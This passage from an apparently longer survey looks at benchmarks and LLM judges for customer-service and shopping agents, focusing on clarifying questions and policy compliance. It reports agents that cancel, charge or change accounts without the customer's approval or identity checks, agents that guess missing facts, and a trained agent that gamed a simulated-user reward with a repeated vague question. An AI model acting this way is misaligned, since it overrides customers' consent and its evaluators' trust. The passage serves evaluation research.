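The overall score is

$$S = \min\left(\min_{c \in C} S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

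where $S_i$ is the score from evaluator $i$, $w_i$ is its weight (3, 2 or 1) and $C$ is the group of critical evaluators. The weighted average can't rise above the lowest critical score, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for a serious failure.

In the paper's example, a customer with seven reservations suspects that some of them overlap. The agent finds the conflicts and cancels the two reservations the customer chooses. The run gets full marks on τ²-bench and 85 from AgentPex. AgentPex deducts points for four harmless stylistic lapses, such as the remark that the new itinerary "makes more sense", under a rule against subjective comments. Rules about messages belong to the critical group, so breaking them caps the score of the whole run.

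### What the broken rules were about

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all of them old models by now. Of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect score, 48 contained at least one violation, or 83%. The published counts by type cover all 140 Claude traces, not just those 58:

| Type of violation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Count |
|---|---|
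| Text for the customer and a tool call in one message | 449 |
| No second look at the record after a change | 30 |
| Arithmetic without the required calculator tool | 11 |
| Subjective comment | 7 |
| All violations, including types without a published count | 723 |

The first type alone accounts for 62% of the total and may also account for nearly all of the 83%. Sharma and colleagues report it "across 128/140 Claude traces". If 128 is the number of traces with this fault, only 12 traces were free of it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect-score traces had it. Then AgentPex would have flagged at most two of the 48 perfect-score traces for other reasons alone.

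Combining text and a tool call in one message can harm the customer. An agent that asks "Shall I cancel these?" and cancels them in the same message has taken away the customer's chance to say no. But an agent that writes "Let me look that up" and opens a profile breaks the same rule, and the count doesn't separate the two cases.

The 30 skipped verifications concern checks after a write action, not whether the agent confirmed that the customer's choice was available before committing to it. In the example above, the agent failed to reload the reservations after cancelling them. Reloading is worthwhile because tools can fail silently. However, that requirement came from the plan that the language model had predicted, and an agent can depart from such a plan without disobeying its instructions.

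Sharma and colleagues do not report how often agents skipped a required confirmation, although the rules that AgentPex extracts include confirmation requirements. The only published figure on a required check before a write action is that o4-mini changed accounts seven times without first verifying the customer's identity. The other two models never did this. τ²-bench's own reward did not reflect the difference, since all three models scored between 37.5% and 41.4%.

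AgentPex can't replace an answer key either. Its score for the rules about messages separated failed runs from successful ones only moderately well. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run would have the lower score about 68% of the time. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some errors in the database don't show in a conversation.

### How many violations the judges missed

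Most of the evidence on PAE's judge concerns its precision, the share of flagged runs that were corrupt. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as judge. They confirmed 30 of 32 flags with GPT-5 as the agent, 34 of 36 with Kimi and 60 of 63 with Mistral, a precision of 93.8% to 95.2%. They also checked 150 randomly sampled judge assessments by hand and confirmed 134. For unnecessary and forbidden tool calls, they compared the trace with the list of expected actions and confirmed about 90% of the flags.

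A judge with high precision can still miss most violations, so its recall also matters, which here is the share of corrupt successes that it flagged. The manual review left out the successes that GPT-5 had passed, including about 165 airline runs, judging by the success rates. If the judge missed one corrupt run for each one it found, about half of GPT-5's airline successes were corrupt, not 27%. The published rates are therefore closer to lower limits than to estimates.

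Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the built-in judge of their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects and the automatic pass/fail gate flagged nothing. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge did write 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), so it filed 113 of these notes under brand voice, and the pass/fail gate didn't use the form at all. PAE's form is better because it has a heading for broken policy and a code for missing checks, but it has no heading for unasked questions, so a judge could misfile those in the same way.

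Missing headings don't explain every failure. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of a committee of three recent models, Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In 30 runs from the benchmark ClawsBench, people found five with violations, and the committee caught one of the five (20% recall). The committee still agreed with the people on 24 of the 30 runs (80%), because most runs had no violations. Five runs with violations are too few to estimate recall reliably, but the example shows that agreement can be high even when recall is low.

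Evaluators can measure recall by planting faults in correct runs, but recall alone can mislead. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a judge on a simulated support desk. When the judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's last reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of planted fault. It flagged correct runs just as often, because none of these faults changed the reply and the judge saw the same text in both versions. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. This is encouraging for PAE, whose judge reads the whole transcript, but the runs came from a scripted agent, and real traces are messier. Evaluators could run a similar test for booking agents with little effort by deleting the customer's yes from a correct trace and checking whether the judge flags it.

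Code can replace an LLM judge when a rule is precise enough. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to play a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its rules. Ordinary code checks 16 of the 20 rules, and an LLM judge initially checked the other four, including explicit confirmation. After a study with human labels, the researchers re-scored all their results with deterministic checks, and the share of rules that the trained customers got the agent to break fell from 60% to 55%.

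### GPT-5 as agent and judge

GPT-5 judged its own runs along with those of its two competitors, and it had the lowest corrupt share. A model may be lenient towards text that resembles its own. The manual review can't show whether this happened, because leniency would cause missed violations, and the review covered only runs that the judge had flagged. So the gap between GPT-5 and the others is less certain than the precision figures suggest.

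Neither Kimi nor Mistral was the judge, so their change in order doesn't have this problem and is probably real. It occurred only in the shop runs, and the full manual review covered only the airline runs, where gating didn't change the order of the three agents. But for Kimi and Mistral to tie in the shop, about a fifth of Mistral's flagged runs would have to be false alarms, and none of Kimi's. In the airline runs, only one in twenty of Mistral's flags was false.

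### Severity, and the cost of a question

The product in PAE doesn't account for the severity of violations. Kimi told a customer that basic-economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention that an upgrade to a higher cabin is allowed. That violates policy faithfulness, which is enough to reduce the run's score to 0, just as charging $209 after the customer agreed to $69 would, though customers would see a large difference between the two. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by operational risk.

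Some evidence suggests that mistakes in write actions deserve more weight. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the odds of a τ-bench run succeeding fall by up to 92% in airline tasks and up to 96% in retail tasks with each additional deviation in a write action. That analysis covers why runs fail, not the harm done in runs that pass, so it supports the heavier weighting only indirectly. Mishra and colleagues give each rule its own severity of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, whereas AgentPex assigns weights to whole groups of rules. AgentPex therefore gives an offhand remark the same critical weight as a missing confirmation, and gives less weight to order-of-steps rules, such as verifying identity before changing an account.

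Weights also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose them, and an average can hide an unauthorized payment if the agent earns enough small credits elsewhere. A strict gate makes sense for a few rules that an agent must never break, and approval before payment is an obvious candidate. An evaluator would learn more by counting incomplete explanations of the baggage allowance separately.

PAE also measures the burden on the customer, as the number of turns in which the customer writes something:

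$$B(\tau) = \left|\{t : A^{C}_{user,t} \neq \emptyset\}\right|$$

Here $A^{C}_{user,t}$ is what the customer says at step $t$ of the run $\tau$. Cao and colleagues introduce the measure because final-state grading gives a 20-turn conversation the same credit as a three-turn one, and customers give up on long conversations. Lower values are better. In the airline tasks, the averages were 4.58 for Kimi, 5.27 for GPT-5 and 5.76 for Mistral.

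Counting customer messages gives the same weight to an answer to a necessary question, an answer to a pointless one, and an approval before payment. In the Lyon booking, the careful agent of trace A needs at least three messages from the customer: the request, the answer about nights and price, and the approval. The agent of trace B guesses everything and needs only one. The agent of trace E asks four superfluous questions but also needs only three messages if it asks all six of its questions at once. By this measure, the guessing agent is best, and the agent that wastes the customer's time is as good as the careful one.

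The burden measure doesn't affect the gated score, so that score doesn't penalize an agent for asking questions. But a developer trying to improve both numbers could lower the burden by removing questions, and removing one would fail the gate only where the policy requires the question or the agent's guess contradicts something the customer has said. To penalize only unnecessary questions, an evaluator has to know which questions were necessary, and τ-bench's tasks don't record that.

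## AppWorld-UL: tasks that require a question to the user

Chen and colleagues at New York University, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities presented AppWorld-UL in July 2026. They started from tasks that needed no questions and removed something from them, so they knew which questions were necessary. The benchmark has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. To pass, an agent has to leave the apps in the right final state and ask the customer for everything it needed to know. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6% of tasks, and one based on GPT-5.5 passed 41.8%.

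### Making a gap in a solvable task

The apps come from *AppWorld*, which has 457 tools and the digital records of about 100 invented people. Its tasks come from templates called scenarios, such as "buy me a shirt in this colour and size." Each scenario has three programs. The first sets up the database for a particular person and fills in the colour and size, the second tests the final database, and the third solves the task, proving that it can be done.

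Chen and colleagues took 34 scenarios from AppWorld's harder test set. *HyperAgent* (2026), which tests a different agent on AppWorld, describes these tasks as needing longer sequences of steps, sometimes in apps that the training tasks don't use. Chen's team then changed each scenario by hand in three ways, spending about six hours on each change. In the shirt example, the original request might be to return the Nike shirt bought on January 15 and buy it in a larger size.

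- To make the request underspecified, they change it to "return the shirt I bought last week" and make sure that the order history has several shirts from that week. The tests still require the return of the Nike shirt.
- To make it infeasible, they take the larger size out of stock. The customer has a fallback, such as keeping the old shirt, and the tests now check for the fallback.
- To make it require confirmation, they leave the larger size in stock but raise its price. There is only one way to carry out the request, but the agent needs the customer's approval first.

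They store whatever the agent now lacks as pairs of questions and answers, such as "Which shirt?" and "The Nike one." A task therefore has four parts:

$$\mathcal{T} = (I, S_0, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{K})$$

$I$ is the customer's instruction, $S_0$ the starting database, $\mathcal{E}$ the tests and $\mathcal{K}$ the set of question-answer pairs. In an ordinary AppWorld task, $\mathcal{K}$ is empty.

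Some of the gaps are hard to notice. In one task, a customer orders three kites and three sleeping pads for a trip with friends, but the researchers deleted the date of the trip. The shop will accept any delivery date, so an agent has to realize for itself that the goods must arrive before the customer leaves.

Another 210 tasks combine two or three of these changes. In one, a customer wants to return a recent order but has several. When the agent asks which, the customer says the last 32. The agent points out that there aren't that many, and the customer changes the number to four. The customer also wants to be asked about anything gift-wrapped. The agent finds a pair of hiking socks and a ukulele, and the customer keeps the socks and returns the ukulele. A program discards combinations that conflict, such as deleting the red shirt from the order history in a task that also depends on choosing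 between shirts of different colours.

Finally, they extend the solution program to message the customer and use the stored answers, then run it against the tests. If it passes, the stored answers are enough to complete the task. Chen and colleagues say the run also shows that the task requires all of the stored information, but running a program that uses the answers can't show that an agent would fail without them. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) also removes information from solvable tasks, then runs agents on the altered tasks to see whether the loss matters. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the finished benchmark, with a customer who refuses to answer.

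### A customer who only answers questions

Agents in AppWorld-UL contact the simulated customer through a message tool. The customer only replies, and the agent decides when the task is finished. In τ-bench, the simulated customer can also steer the conversation and end it, and GPT-5 failed to make two bookings it had promised because the customer ended the conversation first.

The language model that plays the customer has the instruction, the question-answer pairs and the conversation so far. Before replying, it writes down which pair, if any, matches the agent's message. If one matches, it gives the stored answer in natural language. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses almost the same rules in its benchmark, VagueBench, where a question that matches nothing gets a reply such as "no particular preference."

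The agent doesn't have to guess the exact wording of a stored question. In an example from the customer's prompt, the agent must order two white T-shirts in extra large, but only one is in stock. The agent reports this and asks how to proceed, and the customer answers that red would be the next choice, then black, then navy blue. Many of the stored "questions" in infeasible tasks are problem reports like this one.

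Because the simulated customer records each match, a program can count the necessary questions that the agent asked. The customer is therefore also a kind of judge, and a wrong match would distort the score.

### Scoring the result and the questions together

AppWorld's original score is task goal completion (TGC), the share of tasks in which the run passes every test. Chen and colleagues add the condition that the agent must have asked all the required questions, and call the result interactive task goal completion (I-TGC):

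$$\text{I-TGC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i \, Q_i$$

$N$ is the number of tasks, $T_i$ is 1 if the run on task $i$ passes every test, and $Q_i$ is 1 if the agent asked every required question. Each is 0 otherwise. The lucky guess in trace B of the Lyon example would have $T = 1$ and $Q = 0$, so it would fail.

A stricter score, I-SGC, counts a scenario only if the agent succeeds in this sense on all of its variants. This resembles pass^k, but the variants change the people, products or dates instead of repeating the same task. If the right answer differs between variants, I-SGC can therefore also catch an agent that always makes the same assumption.

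The researchers also report question recall and precision. They count a question as necessary only if it matches a stored pair. If a task has two required questions and the agent asks three, one of which matches, its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/3. The agent fails on I-TGC because it missed a required question.

I-TGC uses recall but not precision. Most tasks have several valid solutions, so an agent can have a good reason to ask something that nobody thought to include in $\mathcal{K}$. Listing every reasonable question in advance would be very difficult, and counting unlisted questions as mistakes would penalize sensible agents. But I-TGC doesn't penalize pointless questions either, so the agent in trace E could ask four of them without lowering its score. Pu and colleagues, by contrast, treat each interruption as a burden on the person who has to answer.

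Vague questions can also raise recall if the simulated customer is too helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives an example from training, where the agent's reward depended on how much information it obtained. When the agent asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the simulated customer revealed the next part of its goal, so the agent learned to ask this repeatedly. The customer in AppWorld-UL should deflect such a question because it matches no pair.

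The rule that an agent must ask every question may be too strict for some tasks. In one, a customer has forgotten to invite a coworker to a company celebration, and five coworkers didn't get the email. The task has a question about each of them, and the answer is yes for Brian Ritter and no for the other four. An agent that asks about Brian Ritter first has no obvious reason to ask about the others, but it fails if the program counts all five questions as required.

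### Who asked, and who finished the job

The table gives I-TGC for three of the six models Chen and colleagues tested. The agents write short Python programs to operate the apps.

| Agent | Underspecified | Infeasible | Confirmation | Combined | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 61.8% | 58.8% | 25.7% | 41.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 20.9% | 38.9% |

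On I-SGC, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30.2% overall and 21.3% on the combined tasks. The combined tasks require 2.5 questions on average, and an agent that misses one fails the task. Claude's recall on them was 64.6%. If an agent had a 64.6% chance of asking each question, independently of the others, it would ask both of two required questions only 42% of the time.

Scores on confirmation tasks probably overstate how well agents judge for themselves when to seek approval, because the customer often tells them when to do it. In one task, a customer is shopping for a brother who often forgets to mention items, and tells the agent what to do if the money the brother sent doesn't match the total. In another, a coffee maker costs so little that the agent doesn't need approval. If the agent asks anyway, the simulated customer says approval isn't needed, and the score doesn't drop.

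Underspecified and infeasible tasks each have exactly one required question, and there are 102 tasks of each type. The published percentages therefore convert into numbers of tasks in which the agent asked the question, and in which it asked and then also passed the tests:

| Agent | Underspecified: asked | Underspecified: asked and passed | Infeasible: asked | Infeasible: asked and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
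| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63 | 51 | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 39 | 82 | 63 |
| GLM 5.1 | 45 | 37 | 74 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52 | 29 | 83 | 42 |

GPT-5.5 failed 63 underspecified tasks, and in 50 of them it never asked the question. It failed 39 infeasible tasks, about half of them after asking. All four agents asked much more often on infeasible tasks than on underspecified ones, probably because infeasible tasks produce a visible sign of trouble, such as an error message or an empty search result. In an underspecified task, such as attaching a customer's workout note to an email when there are two such notes, the agent can attach the wrong one without getting an error.

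Kimi K2.6 asked about as often as GPT-5.5 but finished far fewer tasks, so high recall doesn't make an agent reliable. The software around the model matters too. When Chen and colleagues had the models call the tools directly instead of writing programs, Claude's recall fell from 69.4% to 60.4%, but its I-TGC fell much further, from 48.6% to 27.3%. I-TGC therefore also measures how well an agent can operate the apps, so recall is the better measure of whether it asks.

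The researchers describe five ways in which agents fail, without saying how common each one is:

1. The agent doesn't notice that anything is missing or impossible, and goes ahead.
2. It notices the problem but makes up the missing information.
3. It asks for help but doesn't explain the problem clearly enough for the customer to answer.
4. It gets a good answer and then forgets a requirement from the original instruction.
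5. It asks several questions at once and mixes up the answers.

The first two lower recall. The third can too, since a vague question may not match any pair. The last two can happen after the agent has asked everything it should, which would explain some of the 13 underspecified tasks that GPT-5.5 failed after asking.

An earlier abstract by Chen and colleagues described only the 306 tasks with a single change, and reported a best score of 38.2%, by GPT-5. On those three types of task, Claude Opus 4.7 now averages 57.5% and GPT-5.5 averages 52.9%. If the tasks and prompts stayed the same, agents have improved by more than the overall figure of 48.6% suggests, because that figure includes the harder combined tasks. There seem to be no published scores for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. But Claude Opus 5 missed more than half of the necessary questions in iPrefBench, so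 newer models probably haven't solved the problem.

### Telling the agent everything, or nothing

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from having to ask, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in two more conditions. In one, the agent's prompt contained all the question-answer pairs from the start. In the other, the customer refused to give any information.

| Tasks | Customer refuses | Normal run | Agent told everything |
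|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |
| Infeasible | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Confirmation | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Combined | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% |
| All | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% |

GPT-5.5 can clearly do most of these tasks when it has the information. Its score of 78.1% is not far below the 85.3% it scored on the original AppWorld tasks. When it got the information by asking the required question, it did nearly as well, passing 75% of the underspecified tasks and 77% of the infeasible ones.

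The difference between 41.8% and 78.1% still doesn't cleanly measure how much having to ask lowers the score, because the normal runs must also meet the extra condition about questions, while the other two columns only count passed tests. If GPT-5.5 guessed right as often in the 50 underspecified tasks where it didn't ask as it did with the silent customer, about 12 of those runs would have passed the tests. Its score without the extra condition would then be about 50% instead of 38.2%. When an agent knows everything, its prompt also warns it about problems it would otherwise have to discover, such as that the alarm the customer wants would be set for a time in the past.

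The 12.8% estimates how often an agent reaches the right final state without the customer's answers. Some of these successes were probably lucky, but others may not have been. GPT-5.5 passed nine of the infeasible tasks, including all three variants of two scenarios. In those scenarios, it could probably work out an acceptable fallback on its own. In the confirmation tasks, it passed the tests 23 times although the customer had approved nothing. A few of those tasks, like the one with the coffee maker, may not have needed approval. In the rest, an evaluator who checked only the final state would have accepted an action that the customer never agreed to.

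The estimate may also be too low for an agent that never notices missing information. An agent whose customer refuses to answer has often already noticed that something is missing, so it may give up where a less attentive agent would guess.

Requiring an agent to pass every variant of a scenario removes most of the successes due to luck. With the silent customer, GPT-5.5 passed about a quarter of the underspecified tasks, but it passed all the variants of only one scenario in 34. That is close to the rate of about 1.5% ($0.245^3$) expected from independent guesses on three variants.

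Chen and colleagues also report that recall was 100% on successful tasks and only 37% to 40% on failed ones, and conclude that asking is strongly linked to success. Much of this link seems to come from the scoring. They say that a successful task is one that passed the tests, but then some lucky guesses should have brought recall below 100%. If they counted success by I-TGC, recall on successful tasks is 100% by definition. The published figures fit this explanation. GPT-5.5's overall recall was 63.8% and its I-TGC 41.8%. If recall was 100% on those 41.8% of tasks, its average on the others must have been

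$$\frac{63.8 - 41.8}{100 - 41.8} \approx 0.378$$

or 37.8%, which is in the published range. The same calculation gives about 40% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Comparing the same agent with and without the missing information, as the table above does, gives better evidence that the missing information causes the failures. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) made a similar comparison with four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. When facts were missing, the first plan was unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 28% when the agent had all the facts. Zhou used optimization software to determine which missing facts would change the best plan, and added similar-sounding facts that wouldn't change it. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better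 at choosing what to ask than if they had asked indiscriminately.

### Agents with instructions to ask

For AppWorld-UL, Chen and colleagues adapted AppWorld's prompts to include messages to the customer. The new prompts instruct the agent to always ask before doing anything if there are several ways to complete a task and it can't tell which is right. They include an example much like the shirt task, in which the agent finds several pairs of Nike shoes and asks which to buy, and a worked example in which an agent asks the customer two questions. Even so, GPT-5.5 asked the required question in only about half of the underspecified tasks.

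But the same prompts also tell the agent to complete tasks "fully autonomously" and give it complete permission to act in the customer's accounts. An agent could reasonably take this as a reason not to seek approval. The researchers didn't publish runs without the added instructions, so the effect on recall is unknown, though probably positive.

Research on models that interpret images supports this guess. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports on ProactiveBench, where a model sees, for example, an object hidden behind blocks and should ask someone to move them. Hints in the prompt made models ask more often, but average accuracy rose only to 25.8%, no better than chance. Examples of earlier conversations made the results worse, because the models copied the requests in them whether or not they fitted. A worked example could therefore make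 an agent ask more questions without making it better at judging when to ask.

Researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University have tested search agents without such hints. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, contains questions that could refer to several people, periods or versions. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8% correctly without a warning about ambiguity, and the best model answered 43.1% correctly. These scores can't be compared with AppWorld-UL's because looking up facts is too different from shopping, but agents struggled with ambiguous requests on both benchmarks.

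### How the simulated customer compares with real people

Chen and colleagues read 312 of the simulated customer's replies and judged that a person with the same information would have answered similarly in all but four cases (1.3%). This is a good result, but the replies all came from runs by the GPT-5.5 agent on tasks with a single change. GPT-5.5 also played the customer, and a model may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than another model's. The check did not cover the combined tasks, where the customer has to keep several answers apart.

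The researchers also replaced the model that plays the customer. The GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 44.5% with GPT-5, compared with 41.8% with the original model. They consider this stable, but the range of 5.3 percentage points is not much smaller than the 6.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better.

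A simulated user can also reveal too much in a reply that sounds natural. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes an audit of this in a different test, in which an LLM judge listed the hidden details in 667 answers to each of two assistants. The simulated user was told to give one detail at a time, but 20% of its answers to one assistant and 31% of its answers to the other contained two or more. Nearly all the details were on the topic of the question. A similar count for AppWorld-UL would show whether agents sometimes ask one question and also get the answer to another.

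Real people tend to do the opposite and leave out information the agent needs. Zhou recorded 79 sessions with 19 participants and compared their replies with those of an ordinary simulated user. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's. People may well answer a direct question such as "Which shirt?" more completely. If they don't, a booking agent will often need to ask a second question where AppWorld-UL requires only one.

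## EgoUseBench and AM-Bench: telling informed choices from lucky guesses

AppWorld-UL requires an agent to ask every necessary question, but its score doesn't depend on when the agent asks. In the Lyon example, an agent could book Monday to Thursday on a guess and only then ask which nights the customer needs. If the customer answers "Monday to Thursday", the reservation is right and the trace contains the necessary question, even though the agent booked before it had the answer. A customer who wanted two nights would have to pay for three or cancel. To tell an informed choice from a lucky guess, an evaluator must know what information the agent had when it chose.

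Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses its value. They took 84 tasks with missing information from the collection by Pu and colleagues, stopped the agents from asking, and supplied the missing fact at a set point in the run. In one group of short tool-using tasks, the missing fact concerned what the agent was supposed to produce. Agents passed 80% of these tasks at least once in three attempts if they had the fact from the start, and 40% if they never got it. They passed 78% if the fact arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Facts about which data to use kept some of their value until about halfway.

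The groups were small, and Gulati and colleagues overstate the result when they write that any clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none. In code-repair tasks, supplying a missing rule nine tenths of the way through still raised the pass rate from 56% to 68%.

### Shopping from a video

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop for a customer wearing camera glasses. (This Zhejiang University team is not the one that built AppWorld-UL.) The customer can refer to things in view without describing them, and the agent has to work out which product the customer means. The footage comes from recordings of real activities. At each step, the agent gets the next eight seconds of footage as still images, the current web page and any messages from the customer. It then takes one action, such as a click, a search or a question. It has 20 steps in all.

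The websites are local copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps, where the agent puts products in a cart or saves videos and places. Scoring depends only on the final state of the site, so the agent can correct mistakes along the way without losing credit. The cart must contain the right items in the right quantities and nothing else. The agent doesn't have to ask any questions or check out.

In 28 of the 200 main tasks, the request fits more than one object in view. For example, one customer wants the candy right next to a blue Airheads bag, which has Trolli on its left and Russell Stover on its right. If the agent asks a question, its first one gets a prepared reply that clarifies the request, in this case that the customer means the left side. The agent gets this reply however it words the question, so the test measures whether and when an agent asks, but not how well.

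At its first step, GPT-6.1 Terra asked about the two candies, and after getting the reply it added Trolli to the cart. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added Trolli without asking, and all four passed.

### What the agents knew when they chose

These four agents made 112 runs on the 28 tasks and passed 78. Chen and colleagues read each of the 78 up to the step at which the agent selected the item it kept, and gave it one of four labels:

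- Reply: the agent had received the answer that settled which object the customer meant.
- Evidence: the footage and web pages were enough to identify the object, or the same item was right under every plausible reading.
- Unresolved: at least two plausible readings still called for different items.
- Unclear: the reviewers couldn't tell from the trace whether the agent had enough to go on.

An unresolved success is a lucky success, because the agent ended up with the right item without the information to choose it.

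| Agent | Passed, of 28 | Reply | Evidence | Unresolved | Unclear | Lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 23 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 86% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 20 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 100% |
| All four | 78 | 3 | 3 | 69 | 3 | 88% |

The success rate on these tasks was 70%, but the agent was both right and clearly informed in only 6 of the 112 runs (5%).

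The agents may have guessed from weak cues, such as which object was more prominent. If all 34 failed runs were wrong guesses, the agents guessed right about two times in three, compared with the half expected by chance with two equally likely objects. But the four agents worked on the same 28 tasks and sometimes made the same guess, as with the candy, so this is weaker evidence than 103 independent guesses would be. To catch agents that always rely on the same cue, an evaluator could add a second version of each task in which the customer wants the other object.

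Six agents attempted the 28 tasks in two settings, one with the footage arriving during the task and one with all of it available beforehand. They asked a question in only 7 of these 336 runs, always before first selecting an item, so late questions were not the problem. They passed 6 of the 7. The prompt had told the agents that asking was an available action. Agents asked more often in a separate set of tasks that combine an ambiguous request with later changes, where Gemini obtained the reply in 26 of 68 tasks and DeepSeek in 9.

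The researchers assigned the labels by their own reading and don't report how often two people would agree on one. They report agreement only on the quality of the tasks. Two independent reviewers examined 40 tasks and both accepted 36, including 7 of the 8 built around an ambiguous request. The tasks are therefore probably sound, but someone else might decide that the footage in a particular run did identify the object. Even so, 30 of the 69 unresolved labels would have to be wrong for the lucky share to fall to half.

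A reviewer who knows the right answer can easily see evidence for it in the footage that isn't there. Chen and colleagues used the undelivered reply only to check afterwards which object the customer meant. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tests whether agents gather enough information before consequential actions, reviewers likewise considered only what the agent had observed before the action. A review can also miss evidence that the agent did have. A first audit for that benchmark rejected four valid runs because the agents had obtained the evidence in an unexpected way, for example from a different tool.

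The problem also occurs outside shopping. *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate screens, calls a run a "hallucinated success" if it passes although the agent never saw the required evidence. This happened in 37% of Claude's runs on tasks that required inference from context.

### Why a vague task needs a fully specified twin

Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a written version of each task that named what the customer wanted. On the 28 ambiguous tasks, the same four agents then passed 111 of 112 runs, so they clearly knew how to use the websites. (The written version also spares the agent from having to recognize objects in the footage, so ambiguity doesn't account for the whole difference.)

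Without such a comparison, an evaluator can mistake poor tool use for a failure to ask. Suppose two agents each handle 100 vague hotel requests like the one for Lyon. Neither asks any questions, and each makes 30 correct bookings, so both seem to need to ask more. The evaluator then repeats the requests with the nights and the price limit included. The first agent now gets 90 right, but the second gets only 35 because it keeps entering the last night of the stay as the checkout date. Adding the missing details produces 60 more correct bookings for the first agent but only 5 more for the second, which would still book the wrong nights even if it asked perfect questions.

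*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is built around this comparison. It has 48 adapted tasks, mostly office work and computer administration, such as preparing a sales report, scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a folder. Each task comes in one full version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. In the full version of one task, the agent is told to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the ambiguous-goal version, it is told to pick a suitable summary of the file. In the missing-goal version, it is given only the file's location.

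Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent by assembling its input, giving it access to tools and carrying out its tool calls. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

One pair of their results closely resembles the invented example. DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar success rates on underspecified runs in two harnesses, 15.2% in NanoBot and 17.6% in OpenClaw, which alone would suggest the same weakness. On the full versions, it succeeded in 81.3% of runs in NanoBot but only 35.4% in OpenClaw.

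### What missing information cost

AM-Bench scores completion and compliance separately. A run is complete if the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps, and compliant if the agent took no forbidden action. A successful run must be both. In one folder task, the agent set up the permissions correctly but also opened a protected user profile, so the run was complete but not successful. The requirements of the full version apply to all seven versions.

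| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
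| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Success fell from 76.5% to an average of 19.7% across the six underspecified versions. Agents mostly failed to finish tasks when the goal was unclear. They finished about as often as before when a constraint was unclear, but they broke the constraint and rarely asked about it. A booking agent that doesn't know the customer's price limit would probably behave the same way, since nothing stops it from completing the booking.

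The zero in the last row is weaker evidence against the agents than it appears, because they were scored against rules nobody had told them. In the scheduling task, the request even invited them to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The full version prohibits this, but an agent that hadn't been told so could reasonably have done it.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success on the full requests but came fourth and fifth of the five models on the underspecified ones. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which removed details from questions to research agents, similarly found that agents with better scores on complete questions generally dropped more when details were missing. Removing the user's preferences usually lowered scores less than removing the scope of the question.

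### What the questions could have recovered

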